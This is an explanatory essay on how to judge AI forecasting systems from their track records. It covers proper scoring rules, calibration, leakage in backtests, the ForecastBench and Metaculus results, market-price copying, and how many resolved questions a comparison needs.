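# Trusting AI predictions on the strength of a scored track record

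## How forecasts are scored and what a track record consists of

An AI forecasting system is a program, now usually built around one or more large language models, that takes a question about a future event and returns a probability. Its track record is every forecast it registered before anyone knew the outcome, together with the outcomes and the resulting scores. Some of these records are now very good. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with top results in earlier forecasting tournaments. The human results in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professional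 forecasters still finished ahead of the ten best bots in the summer of 2026, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put the lead at 0.26 points per question, far too small to distinguish from chance.

Suppose an AI system has forecast well for a year on elections, petrol prices and product launches, all of which resolved within a few months. A health ministry now asks it how likely a new pathogen is to cause a pandemic within five years, and its forecast is 15%. An official has to decide whether to spend money based on that forecast. The system's track record is the best evidence available, but it includes no questions of this kind. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that nobody yet knows how quickly its performance declines on other kinds, and identifies this as the work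 still to do.

A proof would be better evidence than a track record. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a safety-critical AI system should come with a mathematical model of the world, a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system keeps to them. Where no proof is available, the paper would accept a bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound. It also grants that people may not be able to write a good enough model by hand of something like the world economy. No verifier today can prove how an election will turn out. On such questions an AI system can instead offer a prediction, which people can check against the outcome even if nobody understands how the system arrived at it.

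### Scoring rules and honest reporting

A scoring rule assigns a number to a stated probability once the outcome is known. The choice of rule matters because a forecaster who knows the rule can try to score well instead of trying to predict the event. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a US Weather Bureau paper, Brier (1950) complained that weather forecasters were "playing the system", since it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to analyse the weather. He wanted a rule that would not push forecasters in any undesirable direction, and he thought he had one for probability forecasts.

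Write p for the stated probability and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not. The Brier score of a single forecast is (p − y)², and the score of a record is the average over its questions. Lower is better. A perfect record scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and a forecaster who says 50% every time gets exactly 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so the figures in his paper are twice the modern ones.)

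Now suppose the event really has probability q. With probability q it happens and the forecaster pays (1 − p)²; with probability 1 − q it does not, and the forecaster pays p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last step adds and subtracts q². The term q(1 − q) does not contain p, so the forecast does not affect it. The term (p − q)² is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. If q is 0.7, a report of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, a report of 90% has 0.25, and a report of 100% has 0.30. If q is instead the probability the forecaster believes, the same algebra shows that the forecaster expects the best score by reporting that belief.

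A scoring rule with this property is called proper, meaning that no other report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. One is the distance between forecast and outcome, |p − y|. If the forecaster's true belief is q, the expected penalty for reporting p is q + p(1 − 2q), which is a straight line in p. With q = 0.7, the best report is therefore 100%, which has an expected penalty of 0.30, against 0.42 for the honest 70%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007), the standard treatment of the subject, proves a similar failure for forecasts of continuous quantities. Counting the share of questions on which the forecaster leaned the right way is proper but not strictly proper, because 51% and 99% earn the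 same credit and the forecaster has no reason to report which one it believes.

The other rule in common use is the log score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Higher is better, and 0 is perfect. Its expected value is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), whose slope in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). The slope is zero only at p = q, so the log score is also strictly proper. The two rules differ in how they treat confident errors. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, and one who says 99.9% and is wrong gets 0.998, which is almost the same. Their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and a forecast of 100% that fails scores minus infinity. This difference between the rules matters most when the probabilities being forecast are tiny.

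The Brier and log scores belong to an infinite family of proper scoring rules. According to the short history in *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave a general description of the family in 1956, for questions with finitely many answers, and Leonard Savage's 1971 paper made proper scoring a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. Gneiting and Raftery later gave the complete characterisation. For a yes/no question, any convex curve over the interval from 0 to 1 (one that sags like a hanging chain) defines a proper rule. The curve's height at q is the expected reward of an honest forecaster who believes q. Someone who believes q but reports p expects the height at q of the line that touches the curve at p. That line never rises above the curve, so misreporting never increases the expected reward, and the gap between curve and line is the expected loss. The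 curve −q(1 − q) yields the Brier score with its sign reversed, and q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) yields the log score. Savage also proved that, up to scale, Brier's rule is the only one for yes/no questions under which the expected loss from reporting p when the true probability is q equals the loss from reporting q when the true probability is p.

Many scoring rules reward honest forecasts, so the choice among them depends partly on whom the forecasts are for. Gneiting and Raftery draw on a 1989 result by Schervish about users who take a precaution if the probability exceeds some threshold, which depends on what the precaution costs and what it would save. Every proper score is a weighted sum of such users' losses. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score puts most of its weight near 0 and 1. The official in the ministry has one threshold, and a published average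 may be a poor guide to how the system performs at that threshold.

A proper rule must also suit the type of question. Gneiting and Raftery mention a 2005 machine learning competition that applied the log score for continuous quantities to quantities that took only certain values. Entrants could raise their scores by concentrating probability density on those values. Twenty years later, bot builders on Metaculus found the same trick on questions about whole numbers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month. They submitted spiky curves that raised their scores without showing any more foresight. Metaculus now converts such questions to a discrete format when it finds them.

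### Calibration and discrimination

An average score combines two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that, for example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Discrimination is how well the forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't. Brier's paper includes 85 rain forecasts that show discrimination without calibration. It rained 7% of the time when the forecasters gave less than a 20% chance, and half the time when they gave 80% or more. They could tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but their probabilities were much too high.

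In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to read both abilities off the Brier score. Sort the N forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Group k has n_k forecasts, all at probability P_k, and a fraction f_k of its events happened. Let b be the base rate, the fraction of all N events that happened. Then

Brier score = Σ (n_k/N)(P_k − f_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − b)² + b(1 − b).

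The first sum is miscalibration (called "reliability" in the technical literature), the second is discrimination ("resolution"), and the last term is the uncertainty of the questions. The proof uses the honesty formula above. With the observed frequency f_k in place of q, the formula gives the average score within one group, (P_k − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k). Averaging the first term over the groups gives miscalibration. Averaging the second gives b(1 − b) minus the spread of the group frequencies around the base rate, and that spread is discrimination.

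Three forecasters give probabilities for the same 100 events, 50 of which happen. Forecaster A says 50% for every event. Forecaster B says 80% for 50 events, of which 40 happen, and 20% for the other 50, of which 10 happen. Forecaster C divides the events into the same two groups as B but says 95% and 5%.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
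| A (always 50%) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.693 |
| B (80% or 20%) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 | −0.500 |
| C (95% or 5%) | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 | −0.640 |

A is perfectly calibrated, because half of the events it put at 50% happened, but its forecasts are useless because they told readers nothing about any particular event. Calling a system "well calibrated" is therefore weak praise by itself, especially since a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the events. Brier recognized this too, and noted that the most useful forecasts are generally the ones near 0 and 1.

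C knows as much as B but is overconfident, which adds 0.0225 to its Brier score. That score is still much better than A's. The log score penalizes overconfidence more heavily. Had C said 99% and 1%, its Brier score would have been 0.196, still better than A's, but its log score would have been −0.929, much worse than A's. A claim that a system "beats the baseline" is therefore incomplete unless it names the scoring rule.

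C's fault is also the easier one to fix. A user who has seen the record can read each "95%" as 80% and each "5%" as 20%, which turns C into B. The forecast-verification specialists Zhu and Ebert state that statistical correction can in principle always repair miscalibration but cannot improve discrimination, so no relabelling of A's forecasts will make them informative. Correcting C's forecasts depends on C staying overconfident by the same amount on future questions, which the user cannot be sure of.

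Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a version of Murphy's formula that is simpler to compute. It uses three scores: the score of the forecasts as issued, their score after each is replaced with the observed frequency of its group, and the score of a constant forecast of the base rate. Miscalibration is the first score minus the second (for C, 0.1825 − 0.16), and discrimination is the third minus the second (0.25 − 0.16). The method also works for other scores. Bröcker had already proved, in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), that every proper score can be split this way.

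Real systems give probabilities such as 83% and 84.5% only once each, so every group contains a single forecast. The observed frequency in each group is then 0 or 1, and the corrected forecasts appear to predict every outcome perfectly. Analysts avoid this by pooling nearby probabilities into bins or by fitting a smooth curve. The two components vary somewhat with the method, so small differences in published calibration figures deserve little weight.

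### What a score needs beside it

Uncertainty, the last term in Murphy's formula, depends only on the questions. When 5% of the events in a set of questions happen, a forecaster who says 5% every time scores 0.0475, far better than B's 0.16, while showing no discrimination. Gneiting and Raftery therefore hold that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same questions.

Even on one set, a score means little without a reference forecast, the thing a user would fall back on if the system did not exist. The usual summary is the skill score, which for the Brier score is 1 minus the ratio of the system's score to the reference's. Against a constant 50%, B has a skill of 0.36 and C of 0.27. (Skill scores are in general not quite proper, though Murphy showed that for the Brier version the gain from gaming them fades as the number of forecasts grows.)

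A forecast's apparent skill depends on the reference it is compared with. Siegert scored forecasts of average European summer temperature for 1983 to 2009 with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends Brier's rule to numerical quantities by adding up the scores at every possible threshold. The forecasts had a discrimination of 0.079 degrees when measured against the long-run distribution of temperatures. But Europe was warming, and a simple rule that started from the previous year's temperature did better than the long-run distribution. The discrimination fell to 0.043 degrees when measured against that rule, so a user could have got nearly half of the apparent skill from the rule alone.

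The tournament that Metaculus ran for bots between January and April 2026 shows what goes into a track record. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) is the platform's own analysis of it. Metaculus posted 327 questions, annulled 30, and scored the remaining 297. Of the 327, 56% were yes-or-no questions, 31% required a number and 13% were multiple choice. Each question was open to the bots for an hour and a half, so that they all forecast with roughly the same news available. Ten professional forecasters answered a random sample of the questions, 99 of which counted, and had three days for each. Metaculus hid their forecasts so that no bot could copy them.

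About 67% of the yes/no questions resolved No, close to the platform's usual 70%. A forecaster who knew only the 70% figure and said 30% every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.222. A system's score on such questions should therefore be compared with 0.222, rather than with the 0.25 that results from always saying 50%.

Metaculus reports relative scores instead of Brier scores. For a yes/no question, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability one side gave the actual outcome divided by the probability the other side gave it. A score of −20, about what the bot team averaged in the second quarter of 2025, corresponds to bots giving the actual outcome 82% of the probability that the professionals gave it. The score of −0.26 from summer 2026 corresponds to 99.7%. Both sides answer the same questions, so neither gains an advantage from getting easier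 ones, but relative scores don't measure how accurate either side was on its own.

A bot's track record depends partly on platform rules and technical failures. The platform's software rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability inside the permitted range. This keeps scores from approaching minus infinity, but it also spares bots the penalty for their worst answers. Bots missed questions when a provider went down or an answer came back garbled. Metaculus also allowed builders to switch to a newer model or rewrite a prompt during the season, so a season's score can cover several successive versions of a bot, while a buyer gets only the last one.

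### From past scores to the next forecast

The official in the ministry needs to know the expected error of the next forecast, not how well the system did on earlier ones. Estimating that error from past scores requires an assumption about how past performance relates to future performance.

Suppose B forecasts 80% on question 101. If that question is of the same sort as the first hundred, events like it happen about 80% of the time when B gives that forecast, and the expected Brier score is 0.16. If the event doesn't happen, B will score 0.64, which is no sign that anything was wrong, since one in five such forecasts should end that way. A single outcome can't show whether a single probability was right, so trust in the 80% has to rest on B's record with the group of forecasts to which the user assigns it.

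Suppose instead that question 101 is of a new sort, and that only half of B's 80% forecasts on such questions come true. The expected score is now (0.8 − 0.5)² + 0.25 = 0.34, so the user would do better to ignore B and say 50%, which has an expected score of 0.25. The first hundred questions would look the same in either case, so the official could not work out from them which case applies.

Dalrymple and colleagues use self-driving cars to show that a track record may not hold when conditions change. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, provided it stays in the domain where it was tested. If human drivers get used to such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them, that estimate may no longer hold. For a forecasting system, the domain is the kind of question it is asked, including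 the subject, how far off the answer lies, and how much has been written about similar cases. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the use of powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations, so one should assume that conditions will shift.

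## Checking that a score reflects foresight

A good forecasting score is easier to earn than the self-driving cars' record of a million miles driven, because a program can get one without foresight, by finding the answer in its sources or repeating somebody else's forecast. Neither ability would help the ministry official with a question about a new pathogen, since the answer isn't known yet and there may be no market price to repeat. The official should check how the system earned its record before asking whether that record will hold up on new questions.

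### How answers leak into a backtest

The first check is whether the system registered its forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. Many published scores fail this check because they come from backtests, in which developers ask the system about events that have already happened and try to withhold all information from after some past date. Backtests let developers compare versions of a system without waiting months for events to resolve. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, examined published backtests of language models and found that later information can get in through the questions, the search engine and the model's training.

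A question's inclusion in a test can reveal its answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 could use the question because she had died, making the answer No. A Yes could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. A system could therefore infer the No from the test date and the question's inclusion, without any information about her health. A distant deadline can also reveal a Yes. If a question about civil war in Sudan before 2036 has already been resolved, the war has probably begun. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one test set and at least 10% in another. Testers can avoid it by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

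Questions written from news reports after the event tend to hint at their answers, because the reports mostly cover things that happened. In one such set, even weak classifiers got over 80% of the yes/no questions right. Many of the questions were also too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, such as whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

Search engines are a bigger problem. Most backtests let the system search the web with a date limit, and El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these limits in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they searched for pages dated before the question opened, fetched about 100 of them, and had a language model grade every page for later information. For 41% of the questions, at least one page found through Google revealed the answer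 outright, and for 71%, at least one contained major later evidence. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 55% and 81%.

The pages got past the date limits in several ways. A missile database from 2017 had entries for launches up to 2023. A 2016 article about North Korea appeared beside a list of related stories, including one about a missile launch in December 2023. A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without listing a war, and that absence answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

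El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much the leaks improved forecasts, using 93 yes/no questions from 2025. With clean pages, an open-weight OpenAI model had a Brier score of 0.242, about the same as with no pages and barely better than always answering 50%. With pages that leaked strong evidence or the answer, its score was 0.108. They had picked questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, so the effect would be smaller on an average question. If 41% of the questions in a backtest improved this much and the rest did not, the overall score would go from 0.242 to 0.187, and a system with almost no foresight would look moderately skilled.

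Removing the updated pages does not remove every leak, because today's search engine still determines which old pages appear. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only results from before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, though it became world-famous only with the pandemic.

The model's training data may also include the outcome. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff to warn users that answers about later events are unreliable, but they don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. One version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no knowledge of any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues gave the cutoff as November in their prompt, the model produced the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing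 a visit in October. It is safer to score only predictions of events after the model's release date, provided that nobody has since added news to its standing instructions.

Even researchers trying to separate memory from foresight can get the boundary wrong. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without search, and treated those that resolved on or after 30 June 2025 as new to all the models. But their table lists later cutoffs for three of the four Claude models, one of them January 2026. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.1, had a cutoff of March 2025 and scored 0.183 on these questions, against 0.216 for a constant forecast of the base rate. The other three did slightly worse than Opus 4.1, so the misplaced boundary probably did not inflate the results much. Still, readers could not have detected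 the error from the headline scores without comparing the dates.

Small leaks matter because the claimed margins are often small. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, describes a claim that a model had beaten the human crowd on 177 backtested Metaculus questions, scoring 0.0934 to the crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). Two leaked answers, each turning a score of 0.25 into 0, would have produced a larger margin than that. The model was ahead only after a statistical correction that nobody applied to the crowd's forecasts, and an informal attempt to repeat the result on other questions failed.

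### Replaying the past with frozen evidence

Two benchmarks from 2026 are designed to be as fast as a backtest but without the leaks. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the live web with an archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. Each question has its own cutoff, and a search of the archive returns only posts written before it. Archived posts do not change, which rules out the updated pages and sidebars that let later information past date filters. All nine models tested predated the events. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of them, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179.

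The outcomes nevertheless influenced which questions were in the test. Ye and colleagues wanted events that Reddit had discussed in advance, so they had a language model search the archive and rate how strongly the posts supported the correct answer. They kept only questions with a strong rating, then balanced the set to 106 Yes and 110 No, although 83% of the original questions had resolved No. A real user can't select questions whose available evidence points to the right answer, so reading the archive probably helps less in practice. The scores are also hard to compare with those from ordinary questions. On the original pool, a constant forecast of 17% would have scored about 0.14, better than any of the nine models did on the balanced set.

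Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *FORECASTGYM*, recorded the evidence while the questions were still open. Starting on 14 September 2026, they queried four commercial search services every two days about 150 questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, all due to close within 14 days, and stored the results. Once the outcomes were known, models released before September read the stored results in order and made forecasts. A page saved on 20 September cannot contain news from the 21st, whatever date it carries, and the search results are ranked as a user would have seen them that day.

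They also repeated some of the searches, adding date filters, after 60 of the questions had settled. The results made the outcome nearly explicit for 43%, 60% or 92% of the questions, depending on the service. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.224 on evidence recorded live, but 0.137 and 0.080 on filtered results from two of the services (lower is better). The final market prices scored 0.176 on the full set of questions. A developer relying on the leakiest filter would have concluded that the model was far better than the market, when it was worse.

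On the recorded evidence, every model did worse than the market. The four that Tao and colleagues ranked scored between 0.217 and 0.244, and switching the search service changed Gemini's score by up to 0.043, more than the gap between the best and worst model. When models trailed the market badly, it was usually because they had not been shown a fact that was already public. A model limited to recorded evidence cannot follow up its own leads. A specialised system that searches more thoroughly might do much better, but only a live test would show whether it does.

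### Wrong and disputed resolutions

A correct forecast can still get a bad score if someone judges the outcome incorrectly. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions in mistaken or controversial ways. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found an error rate of 1% to 5% when software with a search engine determines the answers, as it often does for automatically generated questions.

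Suppose 3% of the rulings that resolve questions are wrong, at random. A forecaster with perfect foresight would then have a Brier score of 0.03 instead of 0, and a log score of minus infinity after the first wrong ruling. If the true probability is q and a share e of rulings is wrong, the official answer will be Yes with probability q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e. For q = 99% and e = 3%, this is about 96%, so a forecaster who wants the best score should forecast 96% rather than 99%. Wrong rulings therefore penalise the very high and very low probabilities that a user may most need to trust. Comparisons between forecasters on the same questions are less affected, because a wrong ruling hurts every forecaster who was confident in the correct answer.

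Some rulings also change. In *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), questions about statistics resolve to the latest available figure, so a revision can turn a Yes into a No months later. To check the rulings, a reader can read a sample, find out who made them, and recompute the score without the disputed ones.

### What ForecastBench compares

ForecastBench passes the first check, because every question is about the future when the forecasters answer it. The next step is to check what the forecasters were shown and what their scores are compared with. The benchmark has dataset questions and market questions. Software generates the dataset questions from templates and public statistics, for example whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Forecasters answer each one for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The market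 questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and cover whatever people there are forecasting.

With each market question, forecasters receive the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. AI teams get the questions 24 hours before the deadline. The superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, when 39 of them forecast on 200 questions. Their median forecast was more accurate than the best model's at the time (p < 0.001).

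The AI systems of 2026 answered different questions from the 2024 panel, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust scores for difficulty. On the main leaderboard, it measures a market question's difficulty by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due, and subtracts this from the forecaster's Brier score. An adjusted score of zero means the forecaster did as well as the market, and a negative score means the forecaster did better. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis of the benchmark's published data, covers the 57 market questions from 2024 that had resolved by August 2026. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on these questions and the market scored 0.1003, giving the superforecasters an adjusted score of −0.0173.

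In the July comparison, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best AI system came from the company Cassi AI. Its difference from the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. Entries from xAI had p-values of 0.15 and 0.16, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. High p-values mean that the test found no clear difference between two forecasters, which does not prove they are equally good. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard.

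The institute warned that its extrapolation from the 2024 panel becomes less reliable with time, that rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. The forecast horizons were also short. The name of Cassi's entry includes the date of the 10 May round, so only its one-week and one-month forecasts on dataset questions could have come due by mid-July. The result therefore does not measure how well that system forecasts statistics a year ahead, though the benchmark includes such questions.

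Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the comparison later that month. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The 2024 panel's members worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts. Experiments have found that teams do better. The institute's result applies to individual forecasts made once, not to the service that a Good Judgment client would buy. Good Judgment also points out that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are very different from the novel problems that decision-makers bring to it.

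Its other evidence is weaker. It cites a Financial Times comparison on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system did no better than the market. It also notes that superforecasters put the chance of a cut in September 2025 at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but that is only one forecast. The newspaper's test was also a backtest, although it included controls for the model's existing knowledge. A more serious concern is that, according to its explanations, the AI system relied heavily on market-based trackers.

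### The score of a pure copier

A forecaster who is shown a good market price can score well by repeating it. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Withholding the price doesn't necessarily prevent copying, because human forecasts may turn up in a search or in the training data. The original design of ForecastBench rewarded copying even more, because Karger and colleagues scored unresolved market questions by their distance from the crowd's latest forecast. A system that found that forecast could get a nearly perfect score.

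It matters to the official whether an AI copies its forecasts, because copying works only where somebody else has already made a good forecast. If no market covers the new pathogen, an AI that copies market forecasts can't help, however good its record.

Dominus calculated what a forecaster who only copied the market price would score on the current leaderboard. The institute publishes results as a Brier Index, on which higher is better. For market questions, the index is 100 × (1 − √(A + C)), where A is the adjusted score and C is the market's average Brier score, 0.0769 in August 2026. Copying the price from the due date would give A = 0 and an index of 72.26. Forecasters see a price that is ten days older and less accurate, with a Brier score about 0.0076 higher, so copying it would give an index of 70.93.

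| Forecasts on market questions | Brier Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| The institute's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.93 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models did little better than always predicting 50% when they weren't given the price. They improved by more than 16 points when they had it, but they would have scored higher by repeating the price as their forecast. Someone who saw only the score of 68.1 might have mistaken it for forecasting ability.

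Dominus then tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, against the market price. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The test used the price from the due date, which reflects ten more days of news than the price the forecasters were given, although Dominus describes the two as the same. That comparison is fair for a system that can look up the latest price, but harsh for a model that saw only the older one. On the public leaderboard, 75% of entries scored no better than copying the older price would have, and 88% scored no better than copying the newer one.

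Cassi's system and the superforecasters are the most likely exceptions. Their adjusted scores were −0.0220 and −0.0173, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Others had singled out both before Dominus ran the tests, so they are not simply the luckiest two of 527. The superforecasters could see the market price too, and some of their written explanations refer to it. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a June preprint from Vaticinus Research, reached a similar conclusion by another method. It found that general-purpose frontier models added almost no information beyond the market price, while the superforecasters of 2024 added at least ten times as much.

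These results are consistent with the finding of parity, because the institute tested whether AI systems differ from superforecasters, whereas Dominus tested whether either improves on the market. The best-supported reading is that one or two specialised AI systems may add as much to a market price as good human forecasters do, while the typical entry adds nothing. The AI systems' results on the dataset questions are better evidence of independent forecasting, since those questions come with no market price. But software also has its greatest natural advantage on these questions, because much of the work is looking up past figures and calculating how often they change.

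A system's index from one month cannot be compared with the human index from another. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed, because C rose as more questions resolved. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace the two-year-old panel, but no results appear to be public as of early December.

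### Live contests against people

Contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same weeks avoid both the leaks of a backtest and the need to extrapolate from an old panel. The longest series is FutureEval, in which Metaculus compares its ten best bots with ten professionals. Metaculus published results with intervals for the first four seasons, and its *FutureEval Spring Results* added a fifth. A negative score means the bots did worse than the professionals.

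| Season | Bot team's score per question | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last interval is estimated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports, assuming an ordinary t-test. The bots were far behind the professionals in mid-2025 and close to level with them a year later. The change from spring to summer 2026 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784), and the summer result is probably less precise than the spring one. The summer result is compatible with the bot team typically assigning the actual outcome anywhere from 94% to 106% of the probability that the professionals assign it.

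A team's score overstates the skill of its individual members, because averaging several forecasts cancels some of their errors. When Wilson ranked bots and professionals individually in the summer, professionals took the first four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots was 12.08 points behind the professionals. Somebody buying access to one bot should look at that bot's own record, since neither the team's near-tie nor bots' general progress shows how good it is.

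Bots did better still in the Metaculus Cup, the platform's most popular tournament for human forecasters, which bots may enter but not for prizes. De Neufville (2026), who works with the company Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a Preseen bot finished third in the spring 2026 Cup. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes was leading with 661 points, ahead of the best human with 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. Unlike success in FutureEval, success in the Cup shows only that the best bots can compete with the strongest entrants in an open field, not that they beat a selected team of professionals.

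These contests show that the best AI systems forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or a few months. The evidence is strongest for questions with clear rules on topics in the news. According to Metaculus, all the questions in the spring contest resolved between January and May 2026, so no forecast covered more than about five months. ForecastBench adds evidence on forecasts of public statistics a week to a few months ahead, and of events that already have a market price. It also collects forecasts for one, three, five and ten years ahead, but the first five-year forecasts from a system that entered in May 2026 will not be scored until May 2031.

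## Judging how much a given number of resolved forecasts shows

Luck affects the scores even in a live contest between people and AI systems, because each question resolves only once. The ministry official therefore needs an error bar on the scores before drawing any conclusion from a lead or a near-tie. Its width depends on how many questions have resolved and how closely those questions are linked.

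Suppose a system has given 90% forecasts on 100 unrelated questions. If it is perfectly calibrated, the number of events that happen will average 90, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3. About 95% of the time, the count will fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, a margin of about 6 percentage points either way, so an observed frequency of 85% or 95% is compatible with perfect calibration. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so reducing it to 2 points takes about 860 forecasts of 90%. A record of 300 questions spread evenly over ten bins has only 30 in each, which makes the margin at 90% nearly 11 points, about the size of most deviations in published calibration charts.

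The same reasoning applies to an average score. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends that developers publish a standard error with every average. The standard error is the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of the number of scores. In the Polymarket test by Li and colleagues, which used about 1,500 questions, the 95% interval for each Claude model's Brier score was roughly ±0.01.

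### Comparing two forecasters

Two forecasters who answer the same questions find many of the same ones hard, so subtracting their scores question by question cancels much of the luck. A reader who only checks whether two published intervals overlap will therefore miss some real differences. In Li and colleagues' results, the interval for Claude Opus 4.1's score was 0.173 to 0.193 and the interval for Opus 4.6's was 0.181 to 0.203. These intervals overlap, and if the models had answered separate sets of questions, the margin on the difference would have been about ±0.015. The actual difference was 0.009, which is within that margin, but it was statistically significant because the scores were paired by question.

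A power calculation gives the number of questions needed to detect a difference of a given size. By convention, a difference counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. If the per-question differences have standard deviation s and the true average difference is d, then

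n = (2.8 × s / d)².

If s is 0.15 (an illustrative figure), detecting a true difference of 0.01 in Brier score takes 42² = 1,764 questions, and detecting 0.02 takes a quarter as many. With the same s and 100 questions, the smallest difference the test would reliably detect is 0.042.

The assumed 0.15 is plausible, and some algebra shows what it implies. If one forecaster says p and the other says q, their Brier scores on a question differ by

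(p − y)² − (q − y)² = (p − q)(p + q − 2y).

Changing the outcome y from 0 to 1 shifts the difference between the two forecasts' scores by twice the gap between the forecasts. The standard deviation of that difference equals the gap on a toss-up question and is smaller on more predictable questions. We would expect an s of 0.15 from forecasters who are typically 15 percentage points apart on toss-ups. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate in *Foresight Arena*, which describes a benchmark they run, that detecting an edge of 0.02 over the market price takes about 350 forecasts. This implies a similar s.

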